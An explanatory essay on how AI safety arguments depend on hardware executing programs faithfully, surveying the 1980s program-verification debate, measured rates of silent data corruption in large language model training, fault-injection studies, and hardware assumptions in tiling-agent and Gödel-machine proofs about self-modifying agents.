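# Safety arguments that assume hardware faithfully executes the specified program

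## What does it mean for hardware to execute a program faithfully?

Hardware executes a program faithfully when the physical machine goes through the states that the program's specification prescribes. Computers almost always do this. Many arguments that an AI system is safe are about the program, not the machine that runs it. Some researchers prove that an agent that rewrites its own code will keep its goal, or that a piece of software can never send a forbidden command. Others inspect the stored numbers that make up a trained model, or argue that a learning system's reward signal stays intact. These conclusions hold in the world only if the hardware executes the program faithfully.

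At the end of the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued bitterly over the gap between a program and the machine that runs it, and many of the useful distinctions come from that dispute.

### One comparison, from source code to voltages

Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave an example in reply to James Fetzer (1990), *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a post in an online discussion group. A radiation machine must never emit more than a certain power. Johnson would add a check to the one routine that turns the power on, so that it acts only if the requested power is below the limit. Johnson wrote that one would then know that the program never issues a command for the fatal power. A patient might still be hurt if the computer's "<" operation broke, but Johnson thought this much less likely than a mistake by the operator.

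The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (revised 2025) lists six levels of abstraction in a computational system: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one below it.

The intention is that no patient receives a dangerous dose. The specification turns this into a requirement on the software, for example that the beam stays off unless the requested power is below 100 units. A specification is correct if meeting it protects the patient. Johnson's may not have been correct. Johnson had in mind the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, replied in the same thread that bad programming had caused the machine to release the correct radiation without the filter that should have weakened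 it. A check on the power alone would not have stopped those beams.

The algorithm is simple (compare, then act or refuse), and the source code is one line: `if power < 100, start the beam`. The line is correct if it satisfies the specification in every run that the programming language's rules allow. The source code and the specification are both abstract objects, so a mathematician can settle by proof whether the line is correct.

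A compiler, which is itself a program, translates the line into machine code. The machine code should make the processor load the requested power into a register (a small store inside the processor), compare it with 100, and jump past the beam routine if it is not smaller. The translation is correct if the machine code does what the source code means. A small error, such as using the wrong conditional jump, can make it incorrect. Processors have one conditional jump for numbers that can be negative and another for numbers that can't. In eight bits, the same pattern represents both 200 and −56. With the wrong jump, the processor treats a request for 200 units as −56, which is below 100, and starts the beam.

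The standard for a processor is its instruction set architecture, the published description of what each instruction does to registers and memory. A processor is correct if it changes registers and memory as that description prescribes. For example, after comparing 200 with 100, it must set the flag that controls the jump to "not less". Memory is correct if reading a cell returns the value the program last wrote there.

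Below the architecture, hardware is only voltages and charges. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the usual starting point for deciding when these count as a correct execution. It uses a mapping from physical states to abstract ones, such as "a voltage in this range is a 1". The machine implements the program if, whenever the program goes from state A to state B, a machine in a physical state that maps to A moves to one that maps to B. If any mapping is allowed, this condition is far too easy to satisfy, and even an arrangement of coloured stones will implement something. Engineers avoid the problem by fixing the mapping in advance and judging the machine against it. The philosopher Raymond Turner distinguishes a model from a specification by what people correct after a mismatch. An astronomer corrects the model when a planet departs from it, whereas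 an engineer corrects the computer when it departs from its specification.

A processor can also match its published description and still behave unexpectedly, because the description leaves a lot out. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, give an example with a comparison much like Johnson's. The code reads an entry from a list only if the entry's number is smaller than the length of the list. Many modern processors run ahead on a predicted outcome of the comparison and discard the result if the prediction was wrong. The registers end up correct, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a fast memory close to the processor, and the Spectre attack reads secrets from such traces. A proof that this code touches only the permitted parts of the cache would apply only to a model in which the processor does not run ahead. Calling the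 hardware correct therefore means little unless one also states which description it matches and whether that description covers everything the safety argument depends on.

In 1950, Alan Turing made a related distinction between errors of functioning, in which a faulty machine fails to carry out its instructions, and errors of conclusion, in which a machine carries them out properly but the result is still not what people wanted. Faithful execution rules out only errors of functioning. The missing filter was an error of conclusion, so no improvement in the electronics would have helped.

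### Faults and their causes

A fault is a physical or design defect, or a disturbance, that can make a machine depart from its specification. The simplest effect is a bit flip, in which a stored or transmitted 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse, without any instruction to change it.

Suppose the machine stores its limit of 100 in memory as the eight bits 01100100. Flipping one bit can produce eight other numbers. Three of them (36, 68 and 96) are lower, so the machine would refuse some harmless requests. Four (101, 102, 108 and 116) are a little higher. Only a flip of the leading bit, which gives 228, would let a dangerous request for 200 units pass the check.

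If the machine starts the beam without reporting an error, the wrong result is called silent data corruption. The error is also persistent, meaning it stays in storage and affects later computation, because every comparison uses 228 until someone rewrites the limit. A flip in the marker that controls the jump would spoil a single comparison and then disappear. Memory with error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data and uses them to detect or repair a small number of flips. A common design repairs one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detects two, though an attacker who produces enough flips can get past it.

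The cause of a fault matters as much as its size. Random faults, such as those caused by a particle striking a memory cell, occur regardless of what a bit is for. A manufacturing defect affects one chip and may make it give the same wrong answer to the same calculation for years. A design defect is present in every copy of a chip, so a second processor of the same model, used to check the first, may give the same wrong answer. People also cause faults deliberately. In Rowhammer, the best-known method, a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows, without writing to the cells that change. A random flip in the limit has a one in eight chance of hitting the leading bit, but an attacker with enough control over the position can target that bit.

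### Fetzer's objection

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually machine-checked, that a model of a system meets a specification. C. A. R. Hoare wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science because one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) replied that this conflates algorithms with programs. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about. A program, in Fetzer's sense, is a causal model of that structure that makes a physical machine act, and deduction alone cannot establish what the machine will do. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

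The logician Jon Barwise quotes a later and more careful version of the reasoning, in which conclusive and absolute verification is possible only for purely abstract entities. Verification of physical things, such as a running computer, can only be inconclusive and relative, because all knowledge of physical things carries empirical uncertainty.

This argument is hard to fault, and the dispute was over what follows from its conclusion. Hoare had in effect granted the conclusion later in the same 1969 article, where he wrote that, once someone has proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

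In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said it attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee, and that the same reasoning would condemn most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had in substance made that promise, and that he objected only to pursuing verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

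The supposed straw man had some basis. In a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy wrote that the field's goal was to eliminate tests on individual cases by having the user debug a computer-verifiable proof instead. Yet he also listed the ways in which a verified program can still fail: the machine may break, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler or the proof checker may contain mistakes, and the specification may miss what the customer wanted. He did not think the machine was the main worry, and remarked that programmers would be much better off if machine error were the usual reason for failure.

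By 1990 little disagreement about the logic remained. Fetzer rejected the thesis that proofs give an absolute guarantee of a program's performance, but accepted that they give relative, inconclusive evidence about it. Charlie Martin, an opponent in the online exchange, agreed on both points. Johnson objected to the wording because nothing, including testing, gives an absolute guarantee, and because "inconclusive" understates the value of a method that lets one conclude that a program has no dumb coding errors.

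### What a proof about a model is good for

The most useful reply is Barwise (1989), *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Barwise accepted that people can prove theorems only about a mathematical model of a computer, not about the physical machine, and called treating the two as one the Fallacy of Identification. But all applied mathematics works this way. A theorem about a model applies to the world only as far as the model fits, and the fit needs its own empirical evidence. Models of computers fit rather well, because people built the machines and understand how they work. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young had already argued that a physical AND gate is close enough to the Boolean function it stands for to make Fetzer's objections inconsequential, and that anyone who denies any relation between the two also denies physical science.

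Barwise added the condition that features of the model must correspond to features of the machine "at least in normal circumstances". Tests of that correspondence are usually run in normal circumstances too. The computer scientists Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen, for example, wrote a formal model of the ARM instruction set and checked it extensively against the behaviour of real processors. Such checks are good evidence about ordinary operation, but weaker evidence about a machine under attack or a defect that only a rare combination of inputs brings out. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether, but concedes that testing a computer is not like test-driving a car. A driver can extrapolate from a short drive to a steep hill, but a computer that passes its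 tests may still fail under one very specific condition, like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Murray and van Oorschot explain that a successful Rowhammer attack on a verified system does not invalidate the proof, because the proof is about a model of the system. The model tacitly assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, which is false on the attacked machine. In their account, a proof is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on its assumptions. An auditor can study those assumptions instead of reading thousands of lines of code, provided that someone has written the assumptions down.

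### The conditional and its weight

With the dispute cleared away, the arguments share a form: if the hardware is correct, the system is safe. Write H for "the hardware executes the program faithfully throughout the period in question", and read P(harm | H) as the probability of harm given H. Either H holds or it does not, so

P(harm) = P(H) × P(harm | H) + P(not H) × P(harm | not H).

If the theorem holds and its other premises are true, P(harm | H) is zero and the first product disappears. What remains is

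P(harm) = P(not H) × P(harm | not H).

In practice, people have only upper estimates of the two factors, and their product is an upper bound on the chance of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault occurs in a given year with probability one in a thousand, and that at most one such year in ten thousand would end in harm. The yearly chance of harm is then at most one in ten million. Covering the other items on McCarthy's list requires adding P(not A) to the bound, where A stands for all the premises apart from H. For ordinary software, P(not A) is probably the larger term. Each verified compiler or specification reduces it, so failures of H account for a greater share of the remaining risk.

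Three tests show how much a given argument depends on H. The first is how likely H is to fail. The chance of harm from such a failure can't exceed P(not H), so if faults are rare enough, the other two tests are unnecessary. But H covers every relevant step on every machine involved, so a fault that is very rare per step may be likely over a long run.

Another test is whether a single failure can cause harm. In Johnson's routine it can, because one wrong marker starts the beam. If two separate processors had to approve each request, one wrong marker would not be enough, unless a single event or a shared design defect affected both processors. P(harm | not H) is the average probability of harm across all possible faults, weighted by how likely each fault is. Most random bit flips are harmless, which keeps the average low. An attacker can make harmful faults more likely and so raise the average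 towards one without any change to the hardware.

It also matters whether the error persists or something catches it. A wrong marker endangers one patient, while a limit of 228 endangers every patient until the machine reloads the correct value. The same flip therefore does more damage if the machine reloads its limit once a year than if it does so before each treatment. If the machine also writes the wrong limit into its backups, reloading will not help.

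## How often does real hardware compute something else?

Engineers long attributed silent errors mainly to stray particles that flip bits in healthy chips. They measure the rate of such errors in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of running a device. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 50,000 FIT for unprotected SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, which is about one error every 2.3 years. Error-correcting codes (ECC) make these errors a thousand times rarer. IBM set a target of 114 FIT for silent corruption in its Power4 systems, or roughly one wrong result per thousand years of running. At that rate, P(not H) would be negligible for most programs on a single machine.

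### Processors that repeat the same mistake

In 2021, engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) reported a kind of processor fault that these estimates leave out. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) described "mercurial" cores at Google. These cores (separate processing units on a chip) had passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes computed wrong answers, often with no other symptom. Because the defect could sit in one component of the core, a small change to a program could greatly change how often it went wrong. Most system software relies on the assumption that a broken core stops working, but mercurial cores keep running.

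In Facebook's example, files were missing from a database. Before decompressing a file, a program computed its size to check that it was not empty. For some files it wrongly got 0 and skipped them. The engineers traced the problem to core 59 of one processor. When they computed 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, on that core, the result was 0 every time instead of 156. The core correctly computed 1.1 to the power of 52 as 142, but for the power of 107 it returned 32,809 instead of 26,854. The machine's logs showed no errors, and the engineers had to cut 430,000 lines of low-level code down to 60 to isolate the faulty instruction.

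Running the calculation twice on core 59 and comparing the results would not reveal the error, because both results would be wrong in the same way. ECC would not help either, since many arithmetic circuits lack it.

Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, on the order of one per thousand machines. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate for newer hardware, about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by particles. It attributes the increase to the denser silicon in accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

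These figures are shares of a fleet, not hourly rates, and the risk to a program depends on how many devices it uses. If one device in a thousand is faulty and faults are independent, a program on one device has a 0.1% chance of using a faulty one. The chance of using at least one rises to 63% on 1,000 devices (1 − 0.999^1000) and is close to 100% on 16,000. These probabilities somewhat overstate the danger, because operators remove the faulty devices they find and a faulty device may err only on calculations that the program never performs.

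### Rates in large training runs

The best hourly figures come from training large language models, where a single run can occupy thousands of GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators) for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two early reports. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, a rate of one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

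TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has since searched for such errors much more thoroughly. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training. AEGIS first runs checks that need little computation, such as adding up the results of a matrix multiplication in two ways that should agree. It then confirms a suspected error by repeating calculations when a GPU would otherwise be idle and comparing the results bit by bit. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

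Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. Counting only those three would have given a rate of one incident per 12 million GPU-hours, a sixth of the rate AEGIS found. Meta's six cases were all interruptions, so its figure probably leaves out some corruption that caused no interruption.

The average also hides large differences between GPUs. Every incident that AEGIS confirmed was reproducible on the same GPU, which points to lasting defects rather than particle strikes. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later.

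In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. They reran the work that had first exposed each fault and counted how often the GPU produced a wrong result. The error rate ranged from 100% of runs on some GPUs to one in a hundred million on others. Testing before deployment caught a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared around a year after deployment, probably because heavy use had changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. Temperatures, clock speeds and ECC error counts did not distinguish the defective GPUs from good ones.

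The two ByteDance studies differ on memory errors. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source in their cases because ECC protected it. Lei and colleagues found a GPU in which one bit of a stored number had flipped between being saved and read back, and ECC had not reported an error. So ECC makes silent memory errors rarer but doesn't rule them out, even when nobody is attacking the machine.

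### Same loss, different parameters

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each optimizer step, the training program measures how badly the model predicts some text (the loss), calculates how a change in each parameter would affect the loss (the gradient), and changes all the parameters slightly. An error in any of these operations can persist, because every later step starts from the parameters that the earlier steps produced.

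Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data. They fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results and any difference had to come from a fault. They compared the pairs at three levels.

The lowest-level test covered submodules, the blocks of calculation that make up each layer of the model. After each block, the researchers overwrote the faulty machine's output with the healthy machine's so that errors wouldn't accumulate. Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in this test. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the values in one kind of block were wrong on average, while another machine got fewer than one value in a hundred trillion wrong. Some wrong values were off by more than a hundred times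 the correct value.

Next, they let errors accumulate within each optimizer step but copied the healthy machine's parameters to the other machine at the end of the step. The gradient errors were small. The largest on any machine was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, and on 12 of the machines they never reached 2%.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let training run without correcting any errors. The loss curves from the faulty machines were nearly identical to those from the healthy ones, but the parameters drifted further and further apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, after which its parameters quickly began to diverge too. Most of the machines drifted at similar speeds even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults mainly act as a trigger, putting training on a slightly different path, and that the shape of the loss surface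 then drives the parameters apart.

The loss can stay the same because many different sets of parameters predict equally well. For example, if a model predicts by multiplying its two parameters and the right answer is 6, the parameters 2 and 3 give the same loss as 1 and 6. A language model has billions of parameters, so it has far more ways to reach about the same loss.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on particular tasks. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the model from the healthy machine answered 90.8% of questions correctly. The models from 14 of the faulty machines were about as accurate and disagreed with it on at most 6.2% of the answers. Changing the order of the training data on a healthy machine produced more disagreement, 6.7%. The model from the remaining faulty machine got every question wrong because its loss had spiked near the end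 of training. Two other machines had similar spikes earlier and recovered. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, a later article in IEEE Micro, likewise found on real faulty hardware that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

This is partly reassuring for safety arguments. Ordinary corruption usually produced a model much like one the developers might have got by shuffling their data differently. A safety argument therefore has a fair chance of surviving such corruption if it would hold for any shuffle, but not if it needs the exact parameters prescribed by the training program. Loss and multiple-choice accuracy are also coarse measures, and could easily stay the same even if the model's behavior changed in some rare situation.

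### Where a fault strikes

Researchers can't choose where or when a real faulty machine makes an error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) therefore created errors deliberately for *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They trained small LLaMA-style models on one GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications.

The numbers were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the number's scale) and seven for its digits. In their first experiment, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. If the exponent bits are numbered from j = 0, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. A flip in the lowest exponent bit therefore doubles or halves the number, while a flip at j = 4 multiplies or divides it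 by 65,536.

The effect of an error also depended on when it occurred within a training step. Each step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Errors in the forward pass mostly faded, whereas errors in the backward pass went straight into the parameters. Most training programs shrink any gradient that is too large, and this prevented the worst damage. But if an error made the gradient infinite, the same safeguard shrank it to zero, so in a large run one faulty GPU could waste that step's work on thousands of working ones.

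To repair the damage, Altenbernd and colleagues watched for sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates and repeated any step that looked suspicious. They tested this over 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted for one to five steps:

| Model size (parameters) | Final loss, no faults | Final loss, faults | Final loss, faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
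| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, even though the increases look small. Repeating the suspicious steps recovered all of the lost progress, and detection slowed training by only about 1%.

However, the researchers switched the faults off while they repeated a step. A GPU that errs on a tiny fraction of attempts, as some of ByteDance's did, would probably get the repeat right. One that always fails on a particular input, as core 59 did, would get it wrong again unless the work happened to run on a different part of the chip.

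Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors do not fade in one part of the forward pass. Attention sets how much each earlier word counts when a language model processes the current one. The model scores a "query" for the current word against a "key" for each earlier word, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix the "values", which carry the content. The researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of the training steps, in two models of 124 and 135 million parameters.

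Faults in the values made the loss jump briefly, while faults in the queries and keys barely moved it at first but left it highest at the end of training. Attention weights always sum to one, so incorrect weights do not stand out, and training keeps adjusting the model's parameters to suit the wrong words. Monitoring the loss for sudden jumps would therefore work best on the forward-pass faults that least affect the final loss.

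TrainSDC, the protection that Xia and colleagues built on these findings, computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. It also compares the size of other intermediate values across GPUs and repeats the step if one GPU stands out. Finally, it multiplies the gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass and divides them by the same factor afterwards, so that more of their exponent bits are 1 and a flip is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. TrainSDC took up 1.65% of running time on Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% on Qwen3-0.6B. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, unprotected training of both models failed completely, while protected training ended with a loss within 0.001 of the fault-free run.

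The size comparison alone missed most faults that corrupted only ten numbers, catching 17 of 48 on the Llama model and seven of 48 on the Qwen model. The final loss was almost unchanged, so the missed faults apparently did little harm by that measure. When Xia and colleagues tried the method of Altenbernd and colleagues on their own set-up, it slowed training by 11% to 12%, not 1%, and removed only about 40% of the lasting damage from the ten-number faults. Results like these depend a lot on which faults the researchers choose to inject.

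Both groups injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, and in both experiments the fault was gone when the step was repeated. The experiments are good evidence about how an error spreads through training. They are weaker evidence that repeating a step on the same GPU will fix the error, because the defects that ByteDance confirmed were lasting.

### What the counts leave out

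Some departures from the intended program involve no physical fault. AEGIS once raised an alarm because the training framework had read invalid input and written outside its allocated memory. This changed numbers that should have stayed the same, even though the GPU had carried out its instructions correctly. A count of hardware faults would omit this case, although the effect is the same for someone who reasons only about the training algorithm.

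The larger difficulty is that silent errors enter the statistics only when some other check finds them. The reference page *Silent data corruption* lists three such checks: looking for invalid numbers, looking for jumps in the loss, and repeating calculations. The first two find only errors with large effects. Repetition finds smaller errors, but only in the calculations that are repeated. The one faulty GPU that AEGIS is known to have missed made its error in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. Lei and colleagues looked for other missed GPUs by replaying whole training tasks and found none, but they write that they cannot rule them out.

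People also misdiagnose the errors they notice. In one of ByteDance's cases, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state, and the loss spiked in at least six of them at different steps, which made them suspect the hardware. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers usually look for a software bug first, often for days or weeks, and blame the hardware only when they have no other explanation left. Engineers probably record some hardware faults as bugs that nobody could reproduce.

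Researchers cannot directly measure what share of faults a test misses, because they can only try it on faults they already know about. Lei and colleagues ran the GPU vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines that had previously corrupted data, and the tests caught two. AEGIS caught all eight, but the sample could not have included any machine whose errors had escaped every check.

Monitoring a defective chip closely can make it err less often. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, the error rates of two defective GPUs fell. One machine that Ma and colleagues studied erred at every step when they compared only the gradients, but only rarely when they compared every block of calculation. They think the extra checks left the chip less busy and so less likely to fail.

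The measured rates are therefore closer to lower limits on how often hardware departs from its program, but bounding the chance of harm requires an upper limit. The rates also exclude departures caused by deliberate attacks.

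## Where do proofs about self-modifying agents rely on correct hardware?

An AI system that can rewrite its own program could make a mistake that changes its goal, and every later version would work towards the wrong goal. Some researchers have therefore studied agents that change their program only after proving the change is safe. Such a proof is about what a machine will do when it runs the new program, so it needs premises about the machine.

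### An agent that approves its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known work of this kind. Yudkowsky introduced it in a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent is one whose decision rule approves building successors that use the same rule and goal, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent that modifies itself is a special case, in which the successor replaces the original on the same hardware.

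In the simplest version, every agent has a goal G, such as a water tank being full by noon, and a set of axioms T from which it proves things. The original agent is A1 and its successor is A0. Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 needs a proof that building A0 will turn out well. A0 might never find an action it can prove to be good, and would then do nothing, so A1 tries to prove something slightly weaker, that A0 will either achieve G or leave things undisturbed.

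Write "b → G" for "if the agent does b, G follows". A1 reasons like this:

1. Both agents are meant to follow one rule: do b only if T proves (b → G).
2. A1 inspects the design of A0 and concludes that A0, once built, really will follow the rule. For every action b, A0 does b only if T proves (b → G).
3. A1 would like to add that T is trustworthy. For every action b, if T proves (b → G), then (b → G) is true.
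4. It would follow that whatever A0 does leads to G. If A0 does nothing, it leaves things undisturbed, so A1 can build it.

A1 can't prove step 3 from T, even though it already relies on T for its own decisions. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, for any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. If T could prove step 3 for every action, it would therefore prove (b → G) for every action, including draining the tank, and the agent would approve anything. So if T is useful for choosing actions, A1 can't use it to approve a successor that relies on the same T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

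A1 could get round the obstacle by using stronger axioms than A0, which would let it prove that A0's axioms are trustworthy. But A0's successor would then need weaker axioms still, and so on until the axioms could weaken no further. One of the paper's technical methods for avoiding this is parametric polymorphism. Its proofs contain a number κ, and an agent may trust what its successor proves with κ − 1 in place of κ. Because no agent ever specifies κ's value, every generation can use the same rule.

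The idea later passed peer review in a 2014 conference paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, according to reviews of MIRI's work published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The reviews also discuss *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which addresses self-trust in HOL, a working theorem prover. This later work is about how far an agent can trust its own logic. It makes mistakes in the logic less likely, but it doesn't make the hardware more reliable.

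### Where the transistors come in

The argument relies on correct hardware when A1 inspects the design of A0. A1 examines an arrangement of transistors and concludes that the finished device will take only actions it has proved to be good. To reach that conclusion, A1 needs a hardware axiom, a premise describing how the machine's state changes from step to step. Suppose A0 has a circuit that opens the valve only after its proof checker has accepted a proof. If one transistor in that circuit sticks, A0 may open the valve without a proof. A1's reasoning about T would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the device.

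A1 also runs on a machine, and a fault there could make it accept an invalid proof. An axiom about A0's transistors doesn't cover this, and one about A1's own transistors would not help much, because A1 would be using the faulty machine to reason from it. The risk is greatest when A1 replaces itself on the same chip, because a lasting defect like the one in Facebook's core 59 could corrupt both the check of the new program and the new program's later decisions.

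According to LessWrong's reference page on *tiling agents*, trust between agents can come from proof in a deterministic logical system whose agents all share the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state the hardware assumption in a footnote, refer later to "crisply behaving transistors", and treat the processor as nearly deterministic even when they discuss agents in a probabilistic world. In the post, Yudkowsky expects self-modification to happen, at least in its early stages, within "the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip". He adds that a chip has to use energy to keep its states so crisp, and that the paper's logic fits most other environments poorly.

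He also concedes that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, and defends it with a comparison to chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who couldn't describe even the unlimited player would be confused about chess. I think this is a fair defence of the paper as a study of self-trust, where perfect transistors are a reasonable simplification. Assuming them is much less reasonable in an argument that a particular system is safe.

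The assumption that hardware is correct is far more accurate for a single well-made processor than for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, where silent data corruption occurs roughly once a week.

### Why a probability can't simply replace the certainty

One might try to repair the argument by having A1 conclude only that A0 would follow its rule with probability at least 1 − h, where h is the chance of a harmful hardware fault. The agents would also need a new rule, since they could no longer prove that any action is certain to lead to G. The new rule could allow an agent to do b if the chance of failure is at most d.

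This rule doesn't tile. It lets A0 take actions that fail with probability up to d, and a hardware fault may make A0 fail in some other way with probability h. A1 can therefore only bound its successor A0's probability of failure by d + h, which exceeds A1's limit of d. A1 can approve A0 only if A0 has a stricter limit of d − h, and A0's successor then needs a limit of d − 2h. If d is one in a million and h is one in a billion, the limit reaches zero after 1,000 generations. This is the same problem as with the weakening axioms, except that hardware causes it.

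An agent that compares expected utilities has no fixed limit to use up. It builds a successor if that is better, on average, than the alternatives. But probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified as a further difficulty. In logic, a conclusion still follows when one adds more axioms, so if T proves that opening the valve leads to G, nothing the agent learns later can remove the proof. New evidence can, however, lower a probability. For example, an agent may be 99.999% sure that opening the valve will fill the tank, and then learn that the processor that did the calculation belongs to a batch with a known defect.

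So A1 can't conclude that A0's actions are 99.999% likely to succeed just because A0 acts only when it is 99.999% sure. A1 may know something that A0 doesn't, or A0 may have looked at a misleading selection of the facts. Yudkowsky gives a related example in the comments under the post. A logical agent can let one part of its program suggest actions and another part verify them. The suggester needn't be trustworthy, because the verifier rejects invalid proofs. This safeguard fails when the agent reasons with probabilities, because the suggester could mislead the verifier by presenting some true facts and leaving out others.

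The paper makes only a little progress towards a solution. Its abstract describes "a very crude extension to probabilistic environments and expected utility" and leaves open how a self-modifying probabilistic agent should decide. MIRI researchers also looked for a way to assign probabilities that would let an agent trust its own judgement. Roughly, if the agent learns that it gives a statement a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, its probability for the statement should be between 0.8 and 0.9. They proved that an algorithm can come very close to meeting this condition, but no physical machine could run the algorithm because it uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will ever stop. They also had no algorithm that both met the condition and was certain that it did.

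Some researchers who still work on tiling have moved away from proving every action safe. They prefer to prove safety properties of a whole system that maximises expected value, and then check what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true. This approach would suit hardware well, because the hardware axiom is nearly true.

### The Gödel machine's hardware axioms

Ten years before the tiling paper, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-modifying agent that carries its assumptions about hardware as an explicit list. One long string of bits, s, holds everything in the machine: its program, its memory, its inputs and the proof it is working on. At each time step the hardware computes the next state,

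s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1)),

where Env is the state of the environment and F is a fixed rule built into the hardware. Part of the initial program deals with the outside world, while another part searches for proofs. The search is for a theorem stating that running a certain replacement program now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

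Schmidhuber proves that any replacement found this way is globally optimal, meaning that switching to it is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because the option of searching further already includes every better replacement the search might find later. If waiting for one of those were worth more, the machine could not have proved that switching now was better.

The machine can't prove anything about the effects of running a program without premises about what the hardware does. Schmidhuber gives an example for a 64-bit processor, whose instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction. In plain notation:

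for every time t and every n between 0 and 2^64 − 1, if pointer(t) = n and jump(t) = 0, then pointer(t + 1) = n + 1.

That is, the pointer goes up by one unless a certain bit indicates a jump. A full set of hardware axioms would describe every instruction this way. Writing the axioms down, instead of leaving them implicit in a step such as "A1 inspects the design", lets engineers test each one against the real processor, as Fox and Myreen did with their model of the ARM instruction set.

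The optimality theorem's two stated conditions are that the utility function can be written down formally and that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false. If the machine's pointer skips even one instruction, the axiom about the pointer is false, although it doesn't contradict the other axioms, and the theorem no longer applies.

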